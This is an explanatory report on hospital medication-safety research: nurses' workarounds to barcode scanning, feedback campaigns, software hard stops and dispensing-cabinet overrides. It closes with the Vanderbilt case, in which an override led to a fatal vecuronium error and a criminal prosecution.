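Two studies of medication errors did not find a similar effect of staffing. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and determinants of medication administration errors in clinical wards*, observed nurses at two Dutch hospitals and found no association between errors and the number of patients per nurse, the day of the week, interruptions or experience. In Japan, *Influence of Nursing Time and Staffing on Medication Errors* covers 27,629 ward-days at ten hospitals. Patients received slightly more nursing time in the day shift when an error occurred (2.06 hours each) than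 when none did (1.95 hours), which the researchers say contradicts earlier evidence. Extra nurses are unlikely to cause errors. Wards with sicker patients probably have both more nurses and more drugs to give, and since the Japanese data came from incident reports, better-staffed wards may also have reported more of their mistakes.

Both studies looked at errors, not workarounds, so busy nurses may still take more shortcuts. A trial could test this. Van der Veen and colleagues propose having pharmacy technicians whose only job is to give out the drugs, though they note that this could be expensive and that technicians would know less about the patients.

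### Do the workarounds cause the errors?

How much hospitals would gain by ending workarounds depends on whether workarounds cause errors. If 5% of doses without a workaround and 14% of doses with one contain errors, then about 10.6% of all doses in the Dutch study would contain errors. Ending workarounds would prevent about half of those errors if the workarounds caused all of the difference, but enforcing every scan might change little if something else caused both the workarounds and the errors.

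Time pressure could lead to both workarounds and medication errors. A nurse with eight patients in the evening may skip scanning to save time and may also forget a dose, without either causing the other. The researchers adjusted for some signs of pressure. Their protocol lists hospital, ward type, day, round, drug class, number of drugs and route as factors to take into account, but not the number of patients per nurse, which had the strongest association with workarounds.

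The types of error are another reason for doubt. In the Dutch study, 78% of the errors were omissions, meaning that the patient did not get a prescribed drug. Another 8% were drugs nobody had ordered and 6% were wrong doses. Scanning mainly checks the drug in the nurse's hand, so it has nothing to check when a drug is omitted. Some omissions may also have counted as workarounds simply because a drug that is never picked up is never scanned.

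Still, skipping the system could cause an omission. After scanning the wristband, a nurse can work through the patient's list on the screen and see which drugs are still due. Without that list, a nurse giving drugs from memory, or from whatever is in the tray, might miss one.

A study at a university hospital in Rotterdam allows a better test because it separates the types of error. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning on medication administration*, watched nurses on six wards before and after the hospital introduced scanning. Afterwards, nurses scanned the drug for only 56% of doses, and the researchers compared these with the unscanned doses.

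| Type of error | 911 scanned doses | 719 unscanned doses |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted dose | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Drug not ordered | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Wrong form of the drug | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Wrong dose | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Wrong technique, such as an infusion run too fast | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Wrong handling, such as a suspension not shaken | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Any error | 13.0% | 19.5% |

Omissions account for about half of the overall gap. Without them, the error rates are about 12.7% for scanned doses and 16.0% for unscanned ones, a difference that could partly be due to chance.

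In the other rows, the excess errors among unscanned doses were of the kinds that a scan can catch. Unordered drugs, wrong forms and wrong doses together came to 8.1 errors per 100 unscanned doses, compared with 2.5 per 100 scanned doses. A scanner can't detect a fast infusion or an unshaken bottle, and those errors were about as common or more common when the nurse had scanned. Rushing alone seems unlikely to explain this pattern, because it should have made all kinds of error more common among unscanned doses.

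All five potentially harmful errors in the second period also involved unscanned drugs. Five is a small number, but the chance of this happening would be only about 2% if such errors were equally likely with and without a scan.

This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers added it after the fact and did not adjust it for anything. The unscanned drugs may also have differed from the scanned ones to begin with. Some had no barcode, and nurses complained that the system handled half tablets badly. A drug that is awkward to scan may also be easier to get wrong.

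Potentially harmful errors fell from 3.0% of doses before the change to 0.3% after it, even though nurses scanned the patient's wristband for only 14% of doses. But the hospital had also installed a machine that packed tablets into labeled single doses, and that machine may account for much of the drop.

Skipping the scan probably causes some errors involving the wrong drug, form or dose. The Dutch odds ratio of 3.06 probably overstates the effect, because most of the errors used to calculate it were omissions. It also averages over very different practices, combining workarounds that cancel the check with those that preserve it, a distinction drawn by Lichtner and Dowding.

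### Rules that did not fit the work in Norway

Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021), in *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, examined more closely how a hospital's own rules can hinder scanning. They studied two wards of a 700-bed hospital that was the first in Norway to introduce the technology. Between October 2019 and January 2020, a pharmacist and a pharmacy student watched 44 nurses give 884 drugs to 213 patients. The nurses left 29% of the drugs and 20% of the patients' wristbands unscanned.

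Of the 884 drugs, 688 had a barcode, and nurses scanned 625 of those (91%). Most of the 259 unscanned drugs (196) had no barcode. The other 63 had one that the nurse skipped or could not get the scanner to read.

Nurses on both wards scanned about 70% of drugs, but missed the rest for different reasons. On the first ward, they scanned 97% of the drugs that had barcodes but only 71% of wristbands. On the second, they scanned 86% of the barcoded drugs and 90% of wristbands. The first ward mainly needed more barcodes on its drugs and a way to get the scanner to the patient, while nurses on the second left more barcoded drugs unscanned.

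Many of the problems began before the medication round, when a nurse, usually from the previous shift, filled a drawer for each patient in a medication cart. This nurse also had to package and label drugs by hand, and some nurses kept expired labels to avoid printing new ones. If the nurse filling the drawer did not scan a drug, it failed to scan later for the nurse giving it at the bedside.

Other rules were hard to follow with the equipment the hospital had bought:

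- Nurses were supposed to fill the drawers in advance, but infusion bags, inhalers and eye drops did not fit, so they fetched these during the round from a medication room some distance away.
- Nurses were supposed to scan wristbands at the bedside, but the scanner was wired to a laptop on a bulky cart. A nurse with a single drug to give often left the cart in the hallway.
- Patients' own medicines belonged in the cart or the medication room, but 24 of the 25 that the observers saw were in patients' rooms. The barcode system did not cover them anyway.

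When a doctor changed an order, it was also unclear who should change the contents of the drawer, and the two wards handled this differently.

For 80 patients, at least one drug was missing from the drawer. Nurses fetched the missing drugs for 55 of them, and the other 25 went without during the round. Here an incomplete drawer caused both the omissions and the unscanned drugs, but an observer who recorded only what happened at the bedside could easily mistake one for the cause of the other.

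For 11 patients (5%), scanning still stopped the nurse from giving a drug that a colleague had put in the drawer by mistake. The mix-ups on these wards included an extended-release tablet in place of an ordinary one, a 2 g bag of an antibiotic in place of a 1 g bag, and Lescol, a cholesterol drug, in place of Losec, which reduces stomach acid. Nurses who scanned regularly said they valued the confirmation. Others thought scanning slowed them down and stopped doing it when the ward was busy.

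Mulac and colleagues attribute most departures from policy to policies that interfered with scanning and to poorly designed equipment. This judgment fits what the observers saw, but nobody tested whether changing a rule or replacing the carts would improve scanning. The study also did not measure how many errors the departures caused. Its scanning rates are probably too high, because the observers told nurses the purpose of the study and some nurses admitted they were scanning only because someone was watching.

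### Why the rates are not comparable

In the American override log from 2005, staff bypassed the drug check for 10.3% of doses. Comparing this rate with the newer figures could suggest that Dutch nurses work around scanning six times as often as American nurses.

| Study | What the figure counts | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four American hospitals | Doses with a recorded override of the drug check | Software log | 10.3% |
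| van der Veen and colleagues | Doses with any departure from the ward's procedures | Disguised observation | 62.7% |
| Mulac and colleagues | Drugs that the nurse did not scan | Open observation | 29% |

The studies counted different things. Suppose a nurse scans a loose wristband on a table, scans the drug and gives it to the right patient. The Dutch observers would record a workaround if the ward's procedures required scanning the wristband on the patient's wrist. The Norwegian figure of 29% would not include this dose, because the nurse scanned the drug. The American log would contain two successful scans and no override.

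The method matters as much as the definition, because an observer can see shortcuts that a log does not record. The Norwegian hospital's system kept no override log, so the hospital could not have produced a figure like the American one.

The hospitals were also very different. The American hospitals had installed their systems only six to eighteen months earlier. In the Netherlands, pharmacies supplied the wards with barcoded single doses. In Norway, nurses did much of the labeling, and 22% of the drugs had no barcode.

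The Dutch and Norwegian results are closer on a narrower measure. In the Dutch study, 1,307 of the 5,793 doses (23%) fell into the category that includes scanning nothing at all, while 29% of drugs in the Norwegian study were not scanned. The comparison is still imprecise because the Dutch category also includes other departures from procedure. A hospital can more easily track changes in its own scanning, since it can use one definition and one method throughout.

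## London wards: how scanning declined and what raised it

*Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) tracks scanning on five wards of a London hospital trust for the first 16 months after the trust introduced it. The Dutch and Norwegian researchers measured how often nurses departed from the procedure, but not whether scanning was becoming more or less common. Little of the research is British. In *The impact of Barcode Medication Administration on Patient Safety*, Mahmoud, McErlean and colleagues (2025) found only four UK studies among the 31 they reviewed.

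The trust runs seven hospital sites and launched scanning at all of them in March 2019, as part of a new electronic record system. The researchers extracted the records of 613,868 doses given on the five wards between April 2019 and July 2020, and calculated monthly scanning rates for drugs and wristbands. In February and March 2020, one researcher also watched nurses in eight clinical areas and asked them to talk through what they were doing.

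### Five wards, sixteen months

| Ward | Type | Drugs scanned, average | Change from launch to July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Acute medical | 5.6% | About 25% to about 5% |
| N5 | Neurology and neurosurgery | 7% | About 25% to about 10% |
| N1 | Neurology and neurosurgery | 44.2% | Under 20% to over 55% |
| W4 | Urology | 45% | Over 50%, then halved |
| W2 | Urology | 67% | Over 50%, then halved |

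Scanning fell on every ward except N1. Nurses scanned just under a quarter of all doses, by a rough calculation from the ward figures.

The averages also suggest when scanning declined. Ward A1 started at about 25% but averaged only 5.6%, so most of the drop must have come in the first few months. Ward N5 ended at about 10% but averaged 7%, so it must have spent part of the period below its final rate. Nurses on these two wards seem to have given up on scanning soon after the launch rather than gradually. *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff* (Grailey, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research consistent with this, in which nurses typically developed workarounds within 24 hours of first using the technology.

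COVID-19 can't explain most of the collapse in scanning on A1 and N5, because the pandemic arrived about a year after the launch. It may explain more of the decline on the urology wards. The researchers note that it probably affected practices such as taking scanners into isolation rooms.

A1 was by far the busiest ward, with about 503 doses a day for 54 patients, compared with 70 doses for 11 patients on W2. Staff on A1 almost stopped scanning, which the researchers link to workload and a rapid turnover of emergency patients. This agrees with the Dutch finding on patients per nurse. But workload cannot be the whole explanation, because N1's average scanning rate was six times N5's, although the two wards treated similar patients and gave similar numbers of doses a day.

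On every ward except A1, nurses scanned wristbands more often than drugs. The gap was large on W2, the best ward, where they scanned the wristband for 89% of doses and the drug for 67%. For at least a fifth of doses there, nurses scanned the patient but not the drug, so the software could not check the drug against the order.

Scanning also depended on the form of the drug. On A1, the odds that a nurse scanned a tablet were 4.52 times the odds for drugs in other forms, while for liquids the ratio was only 0.18. Nurses rarely scanned inhalers and ointments. They scanned more during regular medication rounds than at other times, but weekends made no difference. They were no more likely to scan drugs that patients need on time, such as insulin and Parkinson's drugs. The researchers point out that intensive care units, children's wards and stroke patients who cannot swallow tablets depend heavily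 on injections and liquids. Scanning may therefore be least common where a mistake would be most dangerous.

### "Barcode unreadable"

A nurse who did not scan had to choose a reason from a drop-down list before the software would continue. On four of the wards, the most common reason for not scanning a drug was "barcode unreadable", which made up 44% to 75% of entries. On A1 it was "scanner not available", at 62%.

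These entries may not show why nurses didn't scan. Nurses often pick the first item on a list whatever the real reason, and here the first item was "barcode unreadable". The observer also saw nurses in busy areas click past the prompt without trying to scan. A manager who relied on the entries would order better labels for four wards and more scanners for the fifth, which might not fix the problem.

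The entries from A1 are also odd because the main reason for not scanning drugs changed over time from "barcode unreadable" to "scanner not available", while the main reason for not scanning wristbands changed in the opposite direction. A missing scanner should prevent both scans, so it is hard to think of an equipment problem that would produce this pattern.

Nurses did face some real faults, such as medicines that had lost their boxes and barcodes, barcodes that the software did not recognize, slow logins, and workstations too large for the space. The log does not show whether a nurse tried three times to scan a torn label or never picked up the scanner. Still, N1 and N5 belonged to the same trust and presumably used many of the same drugs, so bad barcodes are unlikely to explain much of the gap between them.

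Grailey and colleagues interviewed 27 nurses at a London hospital and watched three medication rounds, where they noticed a sense of "relief" among nurses when the scanner did not work. All the nurses they interviewed thought scanning was good for patient safety, so nurses can evidently believe in scanning and still be glad of a legitimate reason to skip it.

### What nurses did when the software objected

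The five-ward study also looked at what happened when a scan did not match. It used alerts from September 2020 and left out ward A1, where nurses scanned too little for the figures to mean much. The "other alerts" row in this table is the total minus the named types.

| Alert | Number | Nurse changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient's wristband | 114 | 93 (82%) |
| Order belonging to another patient | 13 | 6 (46%) |
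| Stopped or expired order | 117 | 31 (27%) |
| All other alerts | 342 | 86 (25%) |
| Total | 586 | 216 (37%) |

Nurses usually acted on the software's warnings that they had the wrong patient, but usually carried on after other warnings.

A nurse can be right to override an alert. If a patient needs 5 mg and the ward has only 2.5 mg tablets, the nurse can correctly give two, but the software may still warn of a wrong medication. If a wristband is too worn to scan, a nurse may confirm the patient's identity another way, and the log records this as an override too. A high override rate can therefore result from careless nurses or poor alerts, and a hospital cannot tell which from the count alone.

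Not every alert that changes a nurse's mind prevents an error. Nurses catch many mistakes themselves before the patient takes the drug, so they might have caught some of the 93 wrong-wristband scans without the software. In some of those scans, the nurse may have had the right patient but still had the last patient's record open. On the other hand, the software could not warn anyone about the many doses that nurses never scanned.

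### The ward that improved

In July 2019, four months after the launch, a senior staff nurse on N1 started a campaign to increase scanning, with the slogan "we scan because we can". Nurses received regular feedback on their scanning rates, and those who scanned most were recognised. The senior nurses also asked the team what was getting in the way and tried to fix it. By July 2020, drug scanning on the ward had risen from under 20% to over 55%, and wristband scanning from 30% to 75%.

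N5 is a useful comparison because it was very similar to N1 but had no such campaign, and its scanning fell over the same period. But this compares only two wards, and N1 may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. A ward with a nurse willing to run a campaign for two years probably has other advantages. The data also end while the campaign was still running, so they don't show whether nurses would keep scanning without it.

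The interviews by Grailey and colleagues also suggest that senior staff's behaviour affects how often nurses scan. The researchers chose three wards of similar size and layout, where nurses scanned 39.4%, 17% and 6.7% of the drugs that could be scanned. Nurses on all three had the same complaints, including heavy trolleys of fixed height and drugs that would not scan. The wards differed most in whether anyone expected nurses to scan. "I don't get in trouble if I don't use it", said a nurse on the ward with the lowest rate. Another said that when the ward was short of staff, the nurse in charge joined the round and usually skipped scanning to save time.

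A nurse on the ward with the highest scanning rate said there were "no issues with compliance" because the manager enforced scanning, but staff there left about 60% of scannable doses unscanned. Even nurses who see scanning as standard practice may overestimate how often they do it.

### A trial of weekly feedback

Grailey, Brazier and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the barcode*, tested a similar approach more rigorously at a London trust where wards were scanning between 0% and 20% of doses. Starting in August 2021, five wards received feedback on their scanning every week for 18 weeks, while the other 14 wards carried on as before. Nurses helped to design the feedback, which used three ideas from behavioral science:

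- the messenger effect, meaning that people take more notice of some messengers than others, so senior staff delivered the results
- gamification, in the form of friendly competition
- framing, which here meant stressing what nurses had achieved instead of what they had missed

The feedback fitted into existing ward handovers and cost almost nothing, according to Scan4Safety's *Research shows simple feedback dramatically improves NHS staff engagement with barcode scanning*. Scan4Safety is a National Health Service program that promotes barcodes, so it has an interest in favorable results. Ward N1 had developed much the same approach on its own.

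Average drug scanning on the five wards rose from 15.0% to 38.1%. To estimate how much of this rise the feedback caused, the researchers compared the change on these wards with the change on the other 14 over the same weeks. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed scanning equally on all the wards, such as a software update. The estimated effect was 23.1 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A ward's specialty and number of beds made no significant difference.

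This is the best evidence that persuasion can increase scanning, but the researchers selected the five wards rather than assigning them at random. They also measured the scanning rate rather than the number of medication errors, and nurses can raise that rate by scanning duplicate barcodes.

The result was also still far below the 95% that Grailey and colleagues ultimately wanted. Feedback can't help nurses scan drugs whose boxes have no barcode, and in the earlier interview study, the observer never saw a round in which the nurse could scan every drug.

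An American project started from a much higher level of scanning. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes how one unit, from April 2024, held short staff meetings about scanning, posted each nurse's scan rate publicly, and introduced smartphones that could scan barcodes and open patients' records. The share of nurses who met the target of scanning at least 95% of the time was 52% in April and 48% in May, then about 67% from June to August and 83% in September.

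The direction is encouraging, but these are interim figures from a single unit with no comparison group. Before the project began, the share went from 58% in January to 33% in February and 50% in March, so one good month is weak evidence of improvement. The smartphones may also have helped more than the public rankings, since a nurse carrying a scanner doesn't have to find a cart. The figures can't be compared with the London ones, because here a nurse who scans 94% of doses counts as a failure.

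### Old habits return

In the London trial, the feedback had most of its effect in the first six weeks. The estimated gain in that period was 26.3 points, slightly more than the average for the whole trial. Scanning then leveled off, and the gain lasted for 18 weeks. Nobody seems to have published what happened afterwards.

In their 2025 protocol, Mahmoud and colleagues describe scanning as variable at two London trusts six years after both introduced it. Judging by launch dates and other details, these appear to be the trusts in the feedback trial and the five-ward study. Neither local success seems to have led to consistent scanning across its trust.

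Early scanning rates are a poor guide to later ones. In the newsletter item *Ward 6 at HRI take the top spot for scanning oral medications*, CHFT, a hospital trust in northern England, congratulates a ward that scanned 60% of oral medicines in the month after launch. The two urology wards in London also started above 50%, but their rates later fell.

Lichtner, Irnazarow and colleagues (2026), in *Complexities and capabilities of Scan4Safety in NHS hospitals*, found the same worry about relapse in a different use of barcodes. Between 2016 and 2019, the Scan4Safety program paid six English hospital trusts to adopt standard barcodes for patients, products and places. The researchers interviewed 19 people about how the program had gone, most of them connected with one of these trusts. That trust used barcodes to track implants, supplies and beds, but not medicines.

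Interviewees described a risk of staff "reverting back" to their old ways of working. One said that after a few months "complacency comes back in again". The trust responded by repeating the training. Some staff also scanned products after using them, which is too late for a safety alert to help.

"Complacency" may be the wrong explanation. Most of the people interviewed at the trust ran the program or managed supplies, and only a few were doctors or nurses. The London nurses, who were supposed to do the scanning, talked much more about equipment that didn't work and managers who didn't fix it, which are problems that training doesn't solve.

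Lichtner and colleagues also describe a trade-off that helps explain why scanning declines. Staff spend time scanning when they use a product, but much of the benefit comes later and goes to someone else. If a manufacturer recalls a faulty implant, the hospital can quickly find the patients who have it, but only if someone scanned the implant during the operation. Otherwise, staff have to search by hand, or may wrongly conclude from the records that the hospital never used the product. A partly used system can therefore give staff false confidence that they would not have without one.

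With medicines, nurses get more of the benefit directly, because a scan can stop a mistake they are about to make. But few scans do this. Nurses on A1 gave more than 500 doses a day, and scanning each one took extra time.

### Scans that the software requires

Campaigns and feedback leave nurses free to skip a scan. A hard stop, which some prescribing software also uses, blocks the next step until the user meets a condition. *A Quantifiable 3D Closed-Loop Framework for Controlled Substance Safety* (Sun, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with hard stops for narcotics and other tightly controlled drugs at a 1,150-bed hospital in Ningbo, China. Hospitals have to account for these drugs closely because people may steal them.

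The system is called "closed-loop" because it tracks each drug from the stockroom to the patient, and then the empty ampoule until disposal. Before giving a dose, a nurse uses a handheld device to scan the wristband, the order and the drug. The software requires all three scans, and if one fails, it either blocks the nurse from continuing or records the failure in an exception log.

From December 2024 to February 2025, the hospital's logs contained 3,311 occasions that required all three scans. Staff scanned the wristband on 99.82%, the drug on 99.79% and the order on 99.64%. In London, the best ward's drug scanning rate averaged 67%.

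Sun and colleagues attribute the high rates to the software's design, which did not rely on nurses choosing to comply. The 99% rate is therefore good evidence that the block worked and that staff could usually meet its requirements, but not that they found scanning more worthwhile than the London nurses did.

The figure also does not show whether staff scanned the wristband on the patient's arm or a spare one. The researchers did not systematically measure alert fatigue, extra scanning time or attempts to bypass the controls, and they warn against assuming that these problems were absent. They also did not measure harm to patients or test whether the rates would last beyond three months.

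There were 3,303 complete verifications but only 3,299 scans of the order, although each complete verification was supposed to include one. The number of occasions also equals the number of dispensing records, and a single record could cover several tablets or ampoules, so it is unclear whether staff scanned over 99% of the individual items.

The hospital got better at accounting for its drugs. The share of used ampoules that staff failed to return and record within 24 hours fell from 5.61% to 0.78%. This comparison had no control group, and the hospital introduced new cabinets, training, daily checks and clearer responsibilities at the same time as the scans. The hard stops may have contributed, but the study cannot isolate their effect.

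### What a hard stop needs

The Ningbo system depended on equipment that almost always worked. The monitored computer systems ran 99.92% of the time, and the drug cabinets were connected to the network 99.88% of the time. When the network failed, the system stored records locally, and it later transferred all 320 of them successfully.

Staff also had help when something went wrong. The hospital tried the system on three wards for two months and changed the scanning steps and the handling of exceptions in response to staff complaints and suggestions. It then trained and certified nurses and pharmacists. Staff still needed extra support at the bedside for the first two weeks, and pharmacists provided it. The hospital had a written procedure for anomalies, and staff resolved all 52 that the system recorded.

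The workload was also small. The 3,311 occasions come to about 37 a day across 34 departments, while ward A1 in London alone gave about 503 doses a day. A delay that is tolerable for an occasional narcotic dose could halt an ordinary medication round.

Nurses on ward A1 at the London trust blamed a missing scanner for 62% of the drugs they did not scan, or roughly 290 doses a day. They probably often chose that reason because it was convenient, but if it was true for even one in ten of those doses, a hard stop would have held up about 29 doses a day on that ward. The nurses would have needed another way to give those drugs, and if the hospital didn't provide one, they would probably have found their own.

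The British nurse who described wireless dead spots for Patient Safety Learning also explains how this can happen. At the nurse's hospital, staff had to scan a patient's wristband to open the drug cabinet, and they were supposed to make a separate scan for each patient. The queue at the cabinet could last 30 minutes or more, and a nurse might have eight patients. The nurse estimated that a morning round that began at eight would have run until lunchtime, and drugs for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease were often late.

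Nurses scanned one wristband to open the cabinet, took out the drugs for all their patients, up to eight at a time, and carried them onto the ward in pots marked only with bed numbers. When several alarms and hard stops came up in a row, staff ticked the required checks without doing them. This is one nurse's experience, though the writer believes the same things happen across the country.

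## The Vanderbilt death: a drug cabinet override that had become routine

Nurses also bypass the safeguards on automated dispensing cabinets, which normally release only drugs that a pharmacist has approved for the patient. When a patient can't wait for the pharmacist, a nurse can use an override, which unlocks many more drugs. On December 26, 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, used an override to get a sedative but instead took out a drug that paralyzes the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Her patient, Charlene Murphey, died early the next morning, and a jury later convicted Vaught of two felonies.

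### What happened on December 26

The most detailed account is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of American hospital care and sets safety conditions for it. CMS inspectors visited the hospital ten months after the death and wrote the report.

Murphey, 75, had come in two days earlier with bleeding in the brain and was getting better. Before a PET scan, she told staff that she was claustrophobic, and a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. A radiology technician told the inspectors that the nurses in radiology would not give it because they thought Murphey would need monitoring afterwards. The technician said Murphey's own nurse replied that she would not need monitoring and offered to send someone. Vaught, who was helping out across the unit that day and training a new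 colleague, went to give it.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2:47 p.m. | The order for Versed reaches the cabinet | Cabinet log |
| 2:49 p.m. | A pharmacist approves it, so the cabinet can release Versed for Murphey | Cabinet log |
| Before 2:59 p.m. | Vaught looks for Versed among Murphey's approved drugs and does not find it | Vaught's account |
| 2:59 p.m. | Vaught takes out vecuronium, a paralyzing drug, by override | Cabinet log |
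| A few minutes later | Vaught injects the drug in radiology and leaves | Accounts of Vaught and a technician |
| 3:29 p.m. | Staff call the emergency team | Hospital's timeline |

The cabinet listed drugs by their generic names unless the user chose otherwise, so typing "VE" did not bring up Versed, whose generic name is midazolam. Vaught switched to the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first drug on the list. A red box on the screen stated that overrides were for urgent orders.

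Vaught told the inspectors she was talking to her trainee as she searched. Vecuronium is a powder, so she turned the vial over to read how to mix it, but she did not check the name on the front. According to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, she put the vial in a bag and wrote "PET scan Versed 1-2 mg" on the bag. That note is good evidence that she believed she had the right drug.

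Radiology had no barcode scanner. *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), a review by the Florida hospital system UF Health, states that Vaught looked for one. After Vaught left, the technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. One technician guessed that Murphey was alone for about 30 minutes before a hospital transporter found her unresponsive. The emergency team restarted her heart, but her brain was badly damaged.

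When another nurse noticed the name on the vial that afternoon, Vaught immediately told the doctors what she had done. Nobody could establish how much vecuronium Murphey had received. Vaught thought it was one milligram, but the liquid left in the syringes did not show whether she was right.

### Why an override seemed ordinary

Vaught told the Tennessee Board of Nursing in 2021 that nurses used overrides "every day" as part of their practice. According to Michigan Public's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry* (2022), she said that Vanderbilt had told nurses to use overrides to get past delays caused by an overhaul of its electronic records. She also said that Murphey's care alone had taken at least 20 overrides in three days.

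Vaught had an obvious interest in saying this, but others supported parts of it. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a state health investigator had also heard of computer problems affecting the cabinets.

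*Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), by the patient-safety organization ISMP, states that various nurses obtained almost two dozen drugs for Murphey by override in the days before her death. This figure is so close to Vaught's that both may come from the same source.

Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that its nurses widely used overrides to get around delays. Its medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, testified that the cabinets had technical problems in 2017 but that the hospital fixed them weeks before the error. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Vanderbilt Tragedy Gets Uglier* (2021) points out that the federal inspectors' report does not mention whether overrides had become routine on the unit. That would be a case of normalization of deviance, in which departing from the rules comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed.

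Even if the delays were as bad as Vaught described, they probably did not cause this override. According to the log, the cabinet was ready to release Versed ten minutes before she took out the vecuronium. She couldn't find it because she was searching for the wrong name. But on a unit where the cabinet was often slow to receive orders, she would have had little reason to think a missing drug was anything other than another delay.

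Michael Cohen, ISMP's president emeritus, and Lorie Brown, a past president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys, said overrides were also common at other hospitals. According to Michigan Public, both also stressed that vecuronium should not have been so easy to get, even with an override.

### How many overrides are urgent

Nurses often override the cabinet when the patient does not urgently need the drug. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) examined overrides in a children's emergency department, where urgent ones should be most common. It found that the patient frequently did not need the drug immediately and that staff could have avoided the override.

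A hospital that looks only at its overall override rate may miss this. Drug Topics, a pharmacy magazine, describes a dashboard that a five-hospital American system built to track overrides. In the first quarter of the system's 2022 fiscal year, the override rate was 0.78%. But staff had linked only 32.5% of all overrides, and 30.9% of overrides for controlled substances such as narcotics, to a doctor's order.

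If nurses at such a hospital take drugs out of the cabinet 10,000 times, about 78 of those withdrawals will be overrides, and about 53 of the overrides will have no order attached. A doctor may still have given a spoken order in an emergency, which the nurse never linked to the override. Without that link, the hospital can't easily tell whether the nurse was responding to an emergency or taking a shortcut.

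The health system aimed to keep the overall override rate below 1%, which it was already doing, and to raise the share of overrides linked to an order to 75%. The second goal is more useful, because the overall rate counts a bag of saline and a vial of vecuronium equally. A hospital could halve its rate by loading saline orders faster and still leave nurses able to take out a paralyzing drug with two keystrokes. An average across five hospitals can also hide one unit, or one patient, with 20 overrides in three days.

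### The prosecution's case for recklessness

The Nashville district attorney charged Vaught in 2019 with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. Prosecutors defined recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, in a gross departure from the care an ordinary person would take. They did not allege that she meant to hurt Murphey.

The override was central to the prosecutors' case because it gave Vaught access to drugs that no doctor had ordered for Murphey. Court documents stated that she then overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups about taking out a paralyzing drug. To draw up the drug, she had to push a syringe through a cap that read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". Bosen testified that the cabinet pocket that held the drug also had a warning label.

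Prosecutors also argued that Vaught should have noticed that the drug was a powder, since Versed is a liquid. According to NewsChannel 5's *Second day of testimony concludes in trial for RaDonda Vaught* (2022), cabinet records showed that she had taken out Versed six times before. She also left Murphey unmonitored. Assistant district attorney Chad Jackson compared Vaught to a drunk driver and called her conduct worse, as if she had been driving with her eyes closed.

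Her lawyer, Peter Strianse, replied that she could not have recklessly disregarded the warnings if she honestly believed she had the right drug. He also disputed the cause of death. KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted of Neglect and Negligent Homicide for Fatal Drug Error* (2022) reports that the county's chief medical examiner attributed the death to vecuronium but testified that a small dose might not have been lethal. A Vanderbilt neurologist thought the brain injury alone might have killed the patient.

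### ISMP's reply from Just Culture

ISMP accepted the prosecutors' definition of recklessness but argued that Vaught's conduct did not fit it. Its argument relied on Just Culture, an approach to discipline that separates human error, risky choices whose danger the person did not see, and conscious disregard of a known risk. Just Culture aims to base the response on what the person knew and chose, not on how badly things turned out.

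| Type of conduct | Usual response | How ISMP applied it to Vaught |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Console the person and fix the system | Choosing and giving the wrong drug |
| At-risk behavior, where the person does not see the danger or thinks it justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the choice | Using an override when the need was not an emergency, and leaving Murphey unmonitored |
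| Reckless behavior, where the person sees a serious danger and ignores it | Discipline | None |

According to ISMP, prosecutors showed that Vaught had broken rules but not that she knew she was putting Murphey in danger. Nurses at her hospital used overrides every day. Colleagues had discussed Murphey's care with Vaught and did not think monitoring was necessary. ISMP also argued that prosecutors would not have charged Vaught if Murphey had survived, although her choices would have been the same.

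This argument is strongest for the override itself, because a nurse who has seen many harmless overrides has little reason to think the next one is dangerous. Failing to read the name on the vial is harder to excuse, because the override had removed the pharmacist's check, which made the nurse's own check more important. Patient Safety Solutions called the prosecution unjust but wrote "No excuse here" about this failure.

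The drug's powder form is more ambiguous. Vaught noticed that the drug needed mixing but, according to ISMP, concluded that the hospital had bought a substitute because Hurricane Maria had disrupted supplies. Explaining away this warning sign was careless, but it also suggests that she didn't know she was holding the wrong drug.

The warnings, though numerous, may also have been unclear. Patient Safety Solutions argues that a message reserving overrides for urgent orders would not have stopped Vaught, because radiology was going to send Murphey back without a scan unless someone sedated her soon. It recommends a message asking the nurse to confirm that the patient is on a ventilator or about to go on one. That would have made the mistake much more obvious, since Murphey only needed calming before a scan. The same review lists 19 points at which a different action or decision might have prevented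 the death, most of which were not Vaught's responsibility alone.

People who sympathized with Vaught disagreed about whether the hospital should have fired her. Patient Safety Solutions would not have recommended it, but Matthew Garvey, a nursing consultant who trained with her and went to law school because of her case, said he would have.

### The verdict and the hospital's part

On March 25, 2022, the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offense, and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The acquittal fits ISMP's view that she was not reckless, but Tennessee law also allows a homicide conviction for negligence. UF Health notes that Florida has no such offense and requires a much more extreme form of negligence, so it would be harder to convict a nurse there for the same mistake.

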